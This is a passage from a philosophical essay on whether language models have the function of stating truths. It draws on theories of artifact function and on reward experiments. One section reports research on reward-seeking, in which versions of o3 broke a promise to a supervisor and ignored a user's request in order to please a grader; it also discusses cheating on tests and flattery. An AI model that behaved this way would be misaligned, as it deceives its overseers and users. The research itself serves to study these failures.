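Wei and colleagues compared two training rewards. One gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The other gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. The second is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 50 percent, although Wei and colleagues did not state the penalty in each question.

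For each question, the model produced a group of answers, and the software compared each answer's reward with the group's average. It then made answers above the average more probable and those below it less probable. Unlike the weights in pretraining, these answers compete with one another, which brings this training closer to selection.

Suppose a group contains one wrong answer and one "I don't know". Under the two-way reward, both get −1, so neither is better than the average and the model learns nothing from comparing them. Under the three-way reward, they get −1 and 0, so training favors "I don't know". If the group instead contains a correct answer and an "I don't know", training favors the correct answer. The model should therefore come to decline only questions it tends to get wrong.

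On the same four sets of questions as before, Llama trained with the two-way reward answered 36.7 percent correctly and 63.3 percent wrongly, and it never declined. With the three-way reward, it answered 31 percent correctly and 20.5 percent wrongly, which is about 6 fewer correct answers and 43 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. The researchers also selected questions from CRAG that hardly any version of the model could answer, even with retrieved documents. The model trained with the three-way reward declined 84.5 percent of these and got the rest wrong, while the two-way version got nearly all of them wrong.

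The researchers then varied the reward for "I don't know" and kept the others fixed. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected reward for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. Each reward for "I don't know" therefore sets a different level of confidence above which answering has the higher expected reward. The table gives the results on CRAG with retrieved documents.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
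|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% confidence | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% confidence | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% confidence | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

All three models started with the same weights and received the same questions. How many of their answers were false depended on how their trainers scored an admission of ignorance. Even the most cautious model is following its training when it gives an answer that has an 80 percent chance of being right and turns out to be wrong.

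Other experiments give similar results but also show a risk. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" can significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *KARL* (2026) describes how a fixed three-way reward can go wrong early in training, when a model still gets most questions wrong. Many groups of its answers then contain only errors and admissions of ignorance, so training keeps favoring the admissions. The model can settle into declining to answer before it has discovered answers that would have been correct, and it does not recover.

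A model in that state almost never states a falsehood, but it does not tell anyone the truth either. Avoiding falsehoods and supplying truths are different functions, and a reward can favor one at the expense of the other. A model that declined to give Einstein's birthday would avoid stating a false date but fail to supply the true one.

Commercial models also differ in how often they guess, as o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini did on SimpleQA, but this difference does not show what either model is for. A model may guess often because its training rewarded correct answers and ignored errors, so that its guesses are what the training favored. One that often declines to answer may do so because its training rewarded accuracy, because raters liked modest answers, or because it has become too ready to give up. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how the company trained the model.

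### Truth or the grader's approval

A grader, which may be a person, a reward model or a program, assigns all the rewards described here. When the grader favors true answers, one model could earn high rewards by getting things right and another by working out what the grader will reward. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call the second approach reward-seeking. They define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adapts its behavior to what it takes the grader to reward. They point out that the two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior.

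They quote a case from a version of OpenAI's o3 model. A user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the request indicated that the grader rewarded even ones. The model disregarded the user's request and tried to satisfy the grader. The researchers picked this example by hand, so it does not show how common such behavior is.

To measure the tendency, the researchers took versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different points in one long run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on fabricated documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers tried to keep any account of how AI models behaved out of the documents, so that the copies could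 not simply imitate it.

Both copies then faced a programming task that required a certain file-editing tool, which they had to promise a supervisor never to use. With an early version of o3, the copy whose documents said the grader rewarded finished tasks broke the promise 40 percent of the time, and the other copy broke it 24 percent of the time. With a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap between copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The gap also grew in a separate test that gave the models a reason to falsify regulatory reports.

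To check whether the later versions might simply have absorbed the documents better, the researchers also used harmless matters of programming style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks, and set various authorities against each other. The later versions sided with the grader more when it conflicted with someone else. The results changed comparatively little when users conflicted with OpenAI's leaders, or when either conflicted with European law. So the grader's influence in particular seems to have grown. This effect was weaker or uncertain in some of the programming tests, and the researchers claim it only for the kinds of task they tried.

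If a model outputs a statement that it will not use a tool and then uses it, it has produced a false output about its own conduct. Whether it has failed at its function depends on what its training selected for. Telling the truth can be one of a model's functions if it was the regular means of winning approval in training. One could object that training on rewards always favors approval, so winning approval is the model's only function. But natural selection always favors reproduction, and hearts still have the function of pumping blood, because that is how they contribute to reproduction.

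The late version of o3 is a different case because its honesty in the programming task varied with what the grader would supposedly reward. A chameleon that turns green on a leaf and brown on bark is not malfunctioning when it turns brown, because its skin does not have the general function of being green. Similarly, if reinforcement learning gave o3 a mechanism for fitting its behavior to the grader, that mechanism would be working normally when o3 kept a promise for one grader and broke it for another. Breaking the promise would still be dishonest by ordinary standards.

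This comparison assumes that training selected such a mechanism, which the experiment does not establish. Højmark and colleagues measured how the models respond to information about graders, and a response can be a side effect of training without being a function. Other results make the assumption more plausible. The researchers also examined a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests, and found it far more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences than the original. On one matter of programming style, it shifted toward the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

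None of these tests involved facts that a model has to recall, such as birthdays, but the same method could be used for them. One copy of an assistant would learn from documents that graders reward confident dates while users prefer an honest "I don't know". Another copy would learn that graders reward "I don't know" while users prefer confident dates. If both copies could recall what the documents described, and declined to give Adam Kalai's birthday equally often, their restraint would not depend on what graders reward. If only the second copy declined, its "I don't know" would depend on what graders reward, much as the chameleon's green depends on what it is sitting on.

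## Whether the designers' intentions fix the function

Developers choose what a grader rewards to make their model behave in a certain way, but training does not always produce that behavior. If functions come from training, a model that admits ignorance only when its grader seems to approve may be working normally. On an intentional theory, a thing's function is what its makers wanted it to do, so if they wanted a model that always admits ignorance, this one has failed.

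### Functions that come from a maker's purpose

Artiga's *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* describes the simplest intentional theory, on which an object has the function of doing F if and only if an agent designs, produces or uses it intending it to do F. Koslicki's *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority* (2023) describes related accounts on which an artifact is whatever its original designers, inventors or builders intended it to be.

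Theories that base function on designers' intentions can easily explain how a new invention has a function. Gideon Sundback's first zipper had no predecessors that people could have kept because of what they did, but its function was already to join two edges of cloth. ChatGPT could likewise have had a function on the day OpenAI released it.

Millikan's theory gives the same result without treating intentions as basic. For Millikan, an intention itself has a function, which is to bring about what the person intends. A tool made to carry out an intention derives its function from that intention, much as a chameleon's new shade derives its function from the mechanism that produced it. So a corkscrew of an entirely new design has the function of pulling corks even if no one has ever used it.

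A language model could derive functions from two sources in this way. The weights can inherit the training software's function of lowering the loss or raising the reward. If developers use that software to get an assistant that gives right answers, the weights also derive the function of giving right answers. The two functions can conflict. When raters approve of a myth, a model that repeats it performs the first function but fails at the second.

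The philosopher Peter Kroes distinguishes assigning a function, which is an act, from ascribing one, which expresses a belief. Designers who build a chatbot to answer questions assign it that function. When Bergstrom and Ogbunu write that ChatGPT's designers meant it to make up plausible responses, they ascribe a function to it, and an ascription can be false. If the designers' assignment determines the chatbot's function, a critic needs evidence of what the designers intended.

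However, a designer's intention alone may not be enough to fix a function. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, imagines a mad designer who tries to build a spacecraft from matchsticks. Nobody would call the result a spacecraft, because matchsticks could never make one. By the same reasoning, a company could not make a model an oracle just by intending it to be one.

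### Justified belief and a plan for use

Philosophers Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas ask for more than an intention. Their theory is built around the *use plan*, a series of actions, including the handling of objects, that someone takes to reach a goal. One plan for making coffee consists of pouring water into the pot, filling the filter with grounds, and so on. Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, hold that a person justifiably ascribes to an object the function of doing F, relative to a use plan and a body of evidence, just in case three conditions hold:

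- (I) The person believes that the object can do F, and that the plan reaches its goals partly because of this.
- (C) The person can justify these beliefs from the evidence.
- (E) The person has communicated the plan to others and testified to these beliefs, or has received the plan along with testimony that its designer holds them.

The plan separates an object's function from the other things it does. A car pollutes and makes noise, but neither has a role in the plan for traveling by car. One object can have different functions under different plans. Aspirin is a painkiller for someone who takes a high dose for a headache, and a blood thinner for someone who takes a low dose every day. A developer might offer the same chatbot for writing stories and for looking up facts. An invented birthday could work well in a story, but it would defeat the plan of looking up facts.

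Strictly, this is a theory of when people may ascribe a function, not of what gives an object its function. De Ridder connects the two by arguing that if designers are broadly rational and skillful and have good grounds for their beliefs, their intentions determine what an artifact is for. Other people can then take a designer's word that the artifact ought to work, even if they don't know how it works.

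OpenAI's SimpleQA results show the difference between intending a model to do something and justifiably believing that it will. Suppose the company wanted both of its models to answer correctly or decline to answer. The older o4-mini did so on 25 percent of the questions, so someone who knew this could hardly have justified believing it would do so reliably on similar questions. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini did so on 74 percent, which makes the belief more reasonable, though still optimistic. On the simplest intentional theory, both models would have the same function, because the company wanted the same thing from both.

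Houkes and Vermaas can still allow for malfunction, because a justified belief can be false. In De Ridder's example, a practical joker has secretly removed the microphone from a telephone. The owner has every reason to think the telephone can carry a conversation, and so is justified in ascribing that function to it. But once the owner discovers the joke, they lose that belief and, with it, the justification for saying that the telephone is for conversations. The telephone would then no longer count as malfunctioning, which is odd, because discovering a fault doesn't remove it. De Ridder therefore loosens the first condition, so that the user need only believe that the object can do F or that it *should* be able to, for instance because of what its designers communicated about it.

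The looser condition could assign too many functions. If a company's announcement were enough to establish that its model should answer correctly, an exaggerated announcement would give the model a function that the company's own tests did not support. De Ridder's competence requirement prevents this, as long as it applies to the particular claim and not just to the company's general reputation. Even highly competent engineers may have no good grounds for believing that their model can recall obscure birthdays.

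### Opposite conclusions from the same starting point

In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT produces bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is roughly speech produced without concern for whether it is true. They later restated the argument in Scientific American. It goes roughly like this:

1. ChatGPT's designers built it to continue a prompt in a likely way, so that the result resembles human writing.
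2. Likely continuations are often true, but nothing in the process checks whether they are.
3. So the designers built ChatGPT to produce convincing text, not to represent the world.
4. So when ChatGPT produces a falsehood, it has not tried and failed to represent the world, and its true statements are bullshit as well.

"ChatGPT Is Bullshit" rejects the word "hallucination", as Bergstrom and Ogbunu do. When Macbeth sees a dagger that is not there, his normally reliable eyesight has failed. The paper argues that ChatGPT has no normal connection to the world that could fail in this way.

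"ChatGPT is Bullshit" calls bullshit "hard" if the speaker intends to mislead people about what he or she is up to, and "soft" if not. The paper argues confidently that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. It suggests more tentatively that ChatGPT may also produce the hard kind, because the program's primary function is to imitate human speech and so to pass for something with beliefs and intentions. In support, it compares how developers refined the program to artificial selection, so its case rests partly on training and partly on what the designers had in mind.

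*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* also begins with the designers, but concludes that they built ChatGPT to answer questions with true sentences. The article compares ChatGPT to a thermostat whose display reads 70.3°F and to a printer that reports a low cartridge. Neither device has intentions, but their designers made both to state truths, and both do so when they work as intended.

A designer's purpose can cover a statement that the designer never thought about. In another of the article's examples, a father and son, both named Samuel, share an email account, and each gets automated messages from Bank of America addressed to "Samuel". No one at the bank has either man in mind, but each message refers to one of them because of how the bank set up its system. Similarly, a reply about Adam Kalai's birthday can fall under the purposes of DeepSeek's engineers even if they have never heard of him.

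The two arguments mostly agree about how ChatGPT works. The article on names accepts that training uses people's posts only as data about which words follow which. It holds that a model trained on enough of this data comes to answer questions well, and that the designers meant it to. The disagreement is about step 3, where Hicks, Humphries and Slater infer the designers' purpose from the task the program performs at each moment, while the article on names infers it from the result the designers wanted.

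Step 3 does not follow from the first two steps. A quartz watch counts the vibrations of a crystal, and nothing inside it checks the time, but its makers built it to tell the time by counting those vibrations. Predicting words could likewise be a means of giving correct answers. Hicks, Humphries and Slater themselves note that companies hope chatbots will replace web searches and assist doctors, and that accuracy matters for these uses. If the designers' purposes decide the function, those hopes count against step 3.

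One weakness of the comparison with a thermostat is that a thermostat has a sensor, so its display changes with the temperature of the room, whereas a language model with no search tool is connected to Kalai's birthday only through text. The article also relies on the designers' intentions having succeeded, citing ChatGPT's generally correct answers. Those answers are a good reason to think that ChatGPT has the function of answering common questions correctly, but a poor reason to think that models have the function of correctly answering questions they usually get wrong. Also, not every designer would want a language model to produce true statements, since a studio might train one to write dialogue for a pathological liar.

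Some philosophers expect the verdict to vary from model to model for this reason. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, argues that models with suitable guardrails need not bullshit, and that a model's tendency to do so depends on its make-up. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) notes that Bergstrom defines the bullshit of language models by their designers' intent, but it also introduces a "Bullshit Index", a numerical measure of a model's own indifference to truth. A model could score badly on the index even though its designers intended it to be truthful, in which case it would have failed to do what they intended.

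### Routledge's compass

Andrew Routledge, a political theorist at the University of Liverpool, replies to Hicks, Humphries and Slater on both Frankfurt's concept and the technology in *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025). He argues that Frankfurt's bullshitter disregards the truth in pursuit of some further motive. On his account, an actor rehearsing a script is also indifferent to whether the lines are true, but is not bullshitting because he has no such motive, and neither do chatbots.

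Routledge also denies that a chatbot is indifferent to truth, and compares it to a compass. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, but this helps people find geographic north. If a prompt reads "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and", the most probable next word also makes the sentence true. Routledge calls this tracking the truth indirectly, and adds that the accuracy depends on the training data and the fine-tuning.

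The compass is a better comparison than the thermostat because it also shows how an indirect method can fail without a defect. Magnetic north and geographic north lie in nearly the same direction from most inhabited places, but close to the poles they can be far apart, and a working compass there will mislead a traveler who wants geographic north. A model asked for a birthday that its training text never mentions is in a similar position. A model that gets Einstein's birthday wrong is more like a compass that points the wrong way in London, probably because its needle is damaged or there is iron nearby.

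But a thing can track something without having the function of tracking it. A sliver of naturally magnetic rock, floating on a piece of bark, would point north even if nobody had put it there. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, draws on Wright and on Houkes and Vermaas to distinguish several models of function. Either account could be used to distinguish the compass from the rock. On Wright's analysis, the compass is there because it points north, and the rock is not. On Houkes and Vermaas's, the compass has a role in a plan for navigating that its makers can justify and have passed on to travelers.

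Both analyses can also apply to a chatbot. On Wright's analysis, giving true answers is one of a chatbot's functions if the company keeps it running because it gives true answers, and if those answers result from its running. A chatbot that people consult about facts plausibly meets these conditions, though the company may also keep it running because people enjoy talking to it. On Houkes and Vermaas's analysis, the chatbot's function depends on what its developers believed it could do, how well they could support that belief, and what they told people to use it for.

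### What developers say they want

Some developers publish standards for their models. OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. In its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic also asks them to be honest. These documents are good evidence against the claim that developers want only plausible text, though a company has reasons to publish admirable aims even if it gives them little weight in training.

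A standard that OpenAI published in 2026 cannot show what DeepSeek's engineers wanted from the model that guessed Kalai's birthday in 2025. It also can't have guided the training of OpenAI's earlier models, although it may describe an aim the company already had.

Honesty is also different from truth. An honest person who has read in every available book that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon will repeat the myth in good faith. A model could likewise meet a standard of honesty while stating something false, so the function of being honest is not directed at truth. Conversely, a model that presents a guess as knowledge falls short of honesty even if the guess is right.

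Developers also warn that their models can be wrong. ChatGPT's interface has carried a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information. This warning is compatible with the chatbot being for giving correct answers, just as a pregnancy test is for detecting pregnancy even though its leaflet warns that the result may be wrong. The word "mistakes" also implies that the answers are supposed to meet a standard.

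On Houkes and Vermaas's theory, the warning matters because it is part of the plan that the designers communicate, which becomes "ask the chatbot, then check anything important". This plan can still succeed if the user catches a false date. The answer has still failed to do its part, just as a false result from the pregnancy test has failed even if a doctor corrects it, but the developer never testified that every answer would be right.

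### Aims that nobody can yet meet

Developers may want a truthful model long before they can build one. Artiga thinks a new object can have a function it cannot perform, and imagines Sundback with an early zipper prototype that is for joining cloth but does not work yet. Other artifacts never perform their function. The nazar, an eye-shaped amulet, is for protecting against the evil eye, which it cannot do if there is no evil eye. The philosopher Beth Preston calls such functions "phantom functions".

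The failed zipper and the matchstick spacecraft suggest opposite rules, but the difference may be how reasonable the maker's hopes were. Sundback had a workable idea and good materials, whereas nobody has grounds for expecting matchsticks to reach orbit. The amulet is harder to classify because its makers' belief is widespread but probably not justified. Houkes and Vermaas would have to say that people ascribe a function to it without justification.

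Artiga's own theory allows for degrees. In a paradigm case of artifact function, someone with control over the object intends it to do F, and people have reproduced objects of its type partly because they did F. A modern zipper meets both conditions, but Sundback's prototype meets only the first, so it would be a marginal case. The function of giving correct answers could become better established in the same way. The first assistant whose makers wanted accuracy would be like the prototype, while a later one that the company built because people had relied on its predecessors' correct answers would be closer to the modern zipper.

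Designers' aims can therefore set a standard that no one can yet reliably meet, provided the designers have reasonable grounds for thinking their method can work. A false answer is then a functional failure, but not necessarily a malfunction. When Sundback's prototype zipper comes apart, the design may be at fault, whereas a modern zipper that comes apart because of a bent tooth is defective.

A language model's abilities may be at different stages of development. No model can yet recall every birthday on record without a search tool, so failing to recall one is like the failure of the prototype. But developers have already built models that often decline to answer. If a later model with the same aim and similar training never declined, its engineers would have good reason to look for a defect.

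### Truth, helpfulness and appeal

Most developers want answers that are true, help with the user's task, and please people. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that training on human preferences replaces truth with satisfaction, because raters reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which encodes truth. The claim fits raters who can't tell whether an answer is true, but it is too strong for raters who look up the answers and for programs that check proofs.

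Suppose a user writes, "I'm telling my class that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. That's right, isn't it?" and the model warmly agrees. The answer pleases the user but is false. If the developers wanted both truth and appeal, the model has performed one function and failed at another, like a clock radio that plays music but shows the wrong time. Pleasing the user does not cancel the failure, and we would need to know more about the developers' priorities to conclude that they would accept giving up truth for appeal here.

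The Model Spec sets one such priority by making faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the other values. The importance of truth then depends on the request. A falsehood in a ghost story is no failure, because the person who asked for the story doesn't want only true sentences. But a teacher who asks whether a claim is right presumably wants to know, so it is a failure to agree warmly with a false claim in order to please the teacher.

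A company may also have aims that it does not publish, such as keeping people talking to its chatbot for as long as possible. On the simplest intentional theory, this aim gives the chatbot another function, whether or not users know about it. On Houkes and Vermaas's theory, whether it does depends on the plan for using the chatbot. Holding people's attention has no role in the plan that the company gives its users, which is to ask a question and read the answer. It may have a role in a plan that managers share with one another for selling subscriptions. The false answer to the teacher could serve the managers' plan while defeating the teacher's.

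Appealing to users could even become a function that no one intended. Artiga objects to purely intentional theories because a totem pole can have the function of strengthening a tribe's identity even if nobody in the tribe consciously intends it to. Suppose a company opposes flattery but keeps releasing whichever version of its model users rate most highly, and users prefer to be flattered. On an etiological theory, those versions could have the function of flattering people. *Properness and Pluralism in Functional Beauty* describes a theory by Glenn Parsons and Allen Carlson that leaves out designers' intentions. They hold that a product's function is whatever its recent predecessors did that met a need or want in the marketplace and so led to more of them. If people came back to a chatbot mainly because it agreed with them, agreeing with them would be its function.

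These theories explain why such a model flatters, but the company's engineers would still have reason to call the flattery a failure. They wanted a model that tells the teacher the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon, and they will have to change what they reward to get one.

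## Whether the purposes of users and deployers fix the function

The teacher who asks about the Great Wall and the company that offers the chatbot to teachers also have purposes, which may differ from those of the engineers who trained the model. If functions can come from use, the same answer could be a failure for one person and a success for another.

In 1987 the philosopher Daniel Dennett described a coin detector he called a "two-bitser", built in the United States for soft-drink machines. A US quarter puts the detector into a physical state, Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Sometimes the detector mistakenly goes into Q for a worthless metal slug. The owners put up with this because a better detector would cost more than the slugs do.

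Suppose someone then ships the detector to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight, size and composition as a US quarter. The detector goes into Q for quarter-balboas, and the machine sells drinks. Accepting a quarter-balboa was an error in the United States, but in Panama it is a success and accepting a US quarter is the error, even though nothing inside the detector has changed.

Dennett concludes that only the shared intentions of its designers, builders, owners and users make the device a detector of quarters, rather than of quarters and slugs. Its origin is a good reason to call it a quarter detector, since nobody would have built it without that purpose. But he denies that any deeper fact settles what a thing's function is, so when two accounts of it both have good support, there is no fact about which is right.

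Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, also denies that an inventor has the final say about what an object is for. People use old flatirons as doorstops, and an obsolete mainframe computer makes a good boat anchor. Users don't have the final say either, because they can be wrong about an object and their needs can change quickly. Dennett recommends asking what the object would be good at. He concludes that the Antikythera mechanism, a set of bronze gears from an ancient shipwreck, was almost certainly a model of the planets' motions, on the grounds that it would have been a good one.

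This method needs a limit, because if people always took an object to be for whatever it does well, nothing would ever fail. Dennett imagines an inventor who sets out to make an alarm clock and produces something that only works as a paperweight. Without a limit, the failed clock would count as a successful paperweight. The coin detector can fail because its owners need it to tell good coins from slugs, and they lose money when it accepts a slug.

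### Functions that come from deployment

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* applies a similar idea to AI. Under its definition, a system as a whole has the *deployment function* of doing X if agents design, deploy or use it to do X. So a chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict the next token. Producing plausible text therefore cannot be the chatbot's only function.

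The paper sets three requirements for an account of functions that is meant to explain what an AI system's internal states represent:

- **Normativity.** The account must say what the system is supposed to do, so that failing to do it differs from merely doing something else.
- **Misrepresentation.** It must allow a state to represent something wrongly.
- **Explanatory relevance.** It must suit the explanations that researchers want when they study the inside of a model.

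The paper accepts that functions based on training history allow for failure and misrepresentation, but it questions their relevance to researchers who look inside models. These researchers usually want to predict failures and build models that serve people better, so they care about the tasks people now use a model for, which may differ from the tasks it was trained on.

Those researchers still need to know about training. An engineer who wonders why a model invents birthdays should find out whether its training rewarded guesses. But even if training caused the model to give a false date, the answer may be a failure because the company's use of the model requires the right date or none.

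The definition says "design, deploy or use", so one system can have several deployment functions, and they can conflict.

### One sentence in four uses

Suppose four customers send a company's language model the same request for a surprising sentence about the Great Wall, and all four receive "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon." The weights, the prompt and the calculation are the same each time.

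The first customer runs a reference website and publishes the sentence as fact. The model has failed at the function the customer gave it. Whether it has also malfunctioned depends on whether a sound model would have avoided the myth.

The second is a novelist who needs a line for a boastful character. The sentence meets that need, and a true one might have met it equally well.

The third customer writes multiple-choice quizzes and needs a wrong answer that will tempt people. The sentence succeeds for this customer only because it is false. A true sentence would have given the quiz two right answers, and so would have been a failure.

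The use also affects what counts as a defect. Suppose the model denied the myth until a corrupted file made it repeat the myth. For the reference website, the model is now damaged. The quiz writer gets better wrong answers from the same corruption and has no reason to restore the file unless the corruption also harms something the quizzes need, such as grammar.

The fourth customer is a teacher. The company's terms say the service is for writing fiction and nobody should use it to check facts. The teacher reads this, ignores it, and puts the sentence in a lesson. Taken literally, the definition of a deployment function covers this case too, because the teacher uses the model to get facts. The false sentence would then be a failure, as it was for the reference website. Yet it seems odd that one person could set a new standard for the service by ignoring its terms.

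ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes differs from the fiction company's terms, which rule the use out. OpenAI supports that use and advises people to check the answers they get.

### When a use is only misuse

People often open paint cans with screwdrivers. Toyoshima and Jansen, in *Malfunctioning Artifacts*, use this example to distinguish an object's design function, which comes from its designer, from its use function, which comes from what people do with it. If the lid won't move and the screwdriver's tip bends, hardly anyone would return the screwdriver as faulty.

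Toyoshima and Jansen's own account would nevertheless count this as malfunctioning. They hold that an object malfunctions when someone means to use it for a purpose it was not made for and it fails. They apply this even to a pebble used as a paperweight when a very strong gust blows the paper away. Their account is too broad, because nothing is wrong with the pebble.

*The Metaphysics of Malfunction* (Baker 2009) defines malfunction more strictly, as a failure that occurs when a competent operator tries to use an artifact for its intended function under the conditions for which it was designed. A car without gas does not malfunction when it won't start, and neither does a computer that fails when a two-year-old uses it. The teacher's false sentence would not be a malfunction under this definition, because stating facts is not the intended function of a service for writing fiction.

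But if "intended" refers only to the original designers, the definition is too strict for the Panama case. Suppose the coin detector wears out there and starts to reject good quarter-balboas. Nobody is trying to use it for US quarters, so on this reading it could not be malfunctioning, even though its owner would call a mechanic.

Toyoshima and Jansen describe a standard between these two, proposed by the philosopher Amrei Bahr. An object can have a function it isn't currently performing if there are good reasons to believe two things. First, somebody made the object for that purpose, or people regularly use it or others of its type that way. Second, the object can perform the function, or someone could repair it so that it can again. Bahr's example is a chair with a broken leg. People stand on chairs so often that serving as a ladder is one of a chair's functions, and this chair keeps that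 function as long as someone can mend it.

By this standard, a single teacher does not give the fiction service the function of stating facts. But if most customers asked it factual questions for years, the company's terms would become like a label on a kitchen chair that tells people not to stand on it. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), which discusses laws as a kind of artifact, describes more generally how a use function can change what an object is over time and eventually become its proper function.

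Bahr's ability requirement also keeps regular use from creating too many functions. A chatbot that people consult every day can plausibly acquire the function of answering common questions, which it usually gets right, but it does not acquire the function of knowing everyone's birthday just because people keep asking.

Regular use can't be necessary in every case, since the coin detector was for quarter-balboas on its first day in Panama. Its owner controlled the machine, set it up for that coin and sold drinks with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on artifacts reports a much weaker condition from Karen Neander, under which someone who pounds in a nail with the heel of her shoe, believing that it will work, gives the heel that function at once. The entry also observes that "malfunction" seems the right word only when a thing fails at its proper function, and nobody would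 call the shoe a malfunctioning hammer if the heel snapped, though it may be a poor shoe.

So a passing use may give a thing a function in a weak sense, but only a deliberate deployment or an established practice can set a standard for judging whether it has malfunctioned. The reference website can set such a standard for its own service because it pays for the model and publishes its answers. The teacher can complain that the sentence was unhelpful, but not that it was a malfunction.

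### A model that nobody trained

Most models have both a training history and a use, so it is hard to tell which gives a model its function. Donald Davidson's 1987 "Swampman" thought experiment separates history from everything else. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026), which applies it to AI, describes lightning that happens to create an exact copy of a person in a swamp. Like the accidental double that Millikan discusses, Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on a strictly historical theory none of its parts has a function.

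The equivalent for a language model is a file that matches a good chatbot's weights by chance, perhaps because of an electrical surge on a disk. Until someone notices the file, it has no function on either kind of account, because nothing selected it and nobody uses it.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, takes a third view, that the missing history doesn't matter. It argues that Swampman's thoughts match the world so well that it makes sense to treat them as optimized to match it, much as we explain a chess grandmaster's moves by the desire to win. By the same reasoning, the library's file would have meaningful states before anyone opened it. But a good match doesn't seem enough to give something a function, since the floating sliver of magnetic rock doesn't have the function of pointing north until a sailor steers by it.

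Now suppose a librarian finds the file, tries it out and installs it to answer readers' questions. The first reader asks for Einstein's birthday and gets 15 March, which is a day late. On the deployment account, the model has already failed to perform its function.

A historical account could not assign the model a function until it had built up the right history. Landau and Keren report that Nicholas Shea accepts that a new Swampman's states would not yet represent anything definite, but could come to do so as Swampman interacted with the world, learned from feedback and settled into stable patterns of success and failure. Lalor (1998) similarly argues in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* that Swampman's states acquire content once there is the right kind of causal reason for their continued presence. The library's model does not learn, because its weights stay fixed. But if the library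 keeps it for a year because readers get good answers, those answers help explain why it is still there, and the model begins to meet Lalor's condition.

The accounts therefore disagree only about the early days. The deployment account is more plausible here, because it is hard to believe that the answer "15 March" is no failure on the first day but would be one a year later. Millikan could reduce the disagreement by pointing out that the librarian had to copy the file onto a server. The librarian made that copy to answer questions, so the copy could derive a function from the librarian's intention even if the original file had none.

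*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* holds that an accidental duplicate of a language model would not be providing truths, because its outputs would lack the right kind of purpose in their origin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Baker takes a similar view of stop signs. If a cosmic ray turned a sheet of scrap metal red with white lettering, the result would not be a stop sign, because a stop sign needs a maker who understands what stop signs do. But if a road crew found the sheet and bolted it to a post at a junction, the police would probably treat it as a stop sign.

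Even if 15 March is a failure, it is a malfunction only if there is a defect. Nobody designed the file, so the library cannot find a defect by comparing the file with its design. It would have to compare the file with other models that people use for the same job. If those reliably give 14 March, the library has some reason to call its own model defective.

### Copied and repurposed models

People often copy and repurpose trained models. Suppose an airline and a quiz company download the same model. On a historical theory, both copies inherit whatever functions the original gained in training. On the deployment account, the airline's copy is for telling passengers the rules and the quiz company's copy is for writing tempting falsehoods, even if both run on the same computer. Two coin detectors from one factory would likewise differ in function on this account if one were used in Chicago to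 accept U.S. quarters and the other in Panama City to accept quarter-balboas.

Both accounts can be right about the quiz company's copy of the model. If training gave the model the function of answering correctly, a false quiz option fails by that standard but succeeds by the company's. An old flatiron used as a doorstop may still be bad at ironing, but its owner has no reason to mend it. A repurposed model's present use matters more than any function it got from training when deciding whether it needs repair.

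The quiz company might also fine-tune its copy on tempting wrong answers. The copy's training would then favor falsehoods too, and the historical account would agree with the deployment account. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that fine-tuning redirects what a model's states represent. A historical account can therefore recognize a change of purpose when the new owner changes the weights, but it has more difficulty when the owner changes only what the model is used for.

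### Whether malfunction depends on who is asking

If the same sentence can be a failure on a website and a success in a quiz, "malfunction" may seem to mean little more than "something I didn't want". In that case, an engineer could investigate only people's preferences.

The usual reply is that the functions of artifacts have always depended on people. Baker compares them to debts and driver's licenses, which could not exist in a world without beliefs and intentions but are still real. A debtor can't escape a debt by ceasing to believe in it, and Baker holds that malfunctions are as much a part of the world as telephones.

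The objection is mistaken because whether an output is an error can depend on its use without depending on who is asking. Accepting a quarter-balboa is an error for a drinks machine in Chicago, even if a visitor from Panama thinks the machine ought to take it. Similarly, the quiz writer can agree that the sentence about the Great Wall was a failure for the reference website, and the website's editor can agree that it was a success for the quiz. The two don't disagree and only need to say which use they mean.

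Some uses are too vague for this to help. Suppose someone at a dinner party asks a chatbot for an amazing fact about the Great Wall, partly to learn something and partly to amuse the guests, and the chatbot gives a false sentence that amuses them. There may be no answer to whether the chatbot failed, and Dennett would not expect one. This doesn't make the clear cases vague, and a vague case can become clearer if, for example, a guest asks the chatbot whether the sentence is really true, because that guest wants a fact.

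### A model that never could do the job

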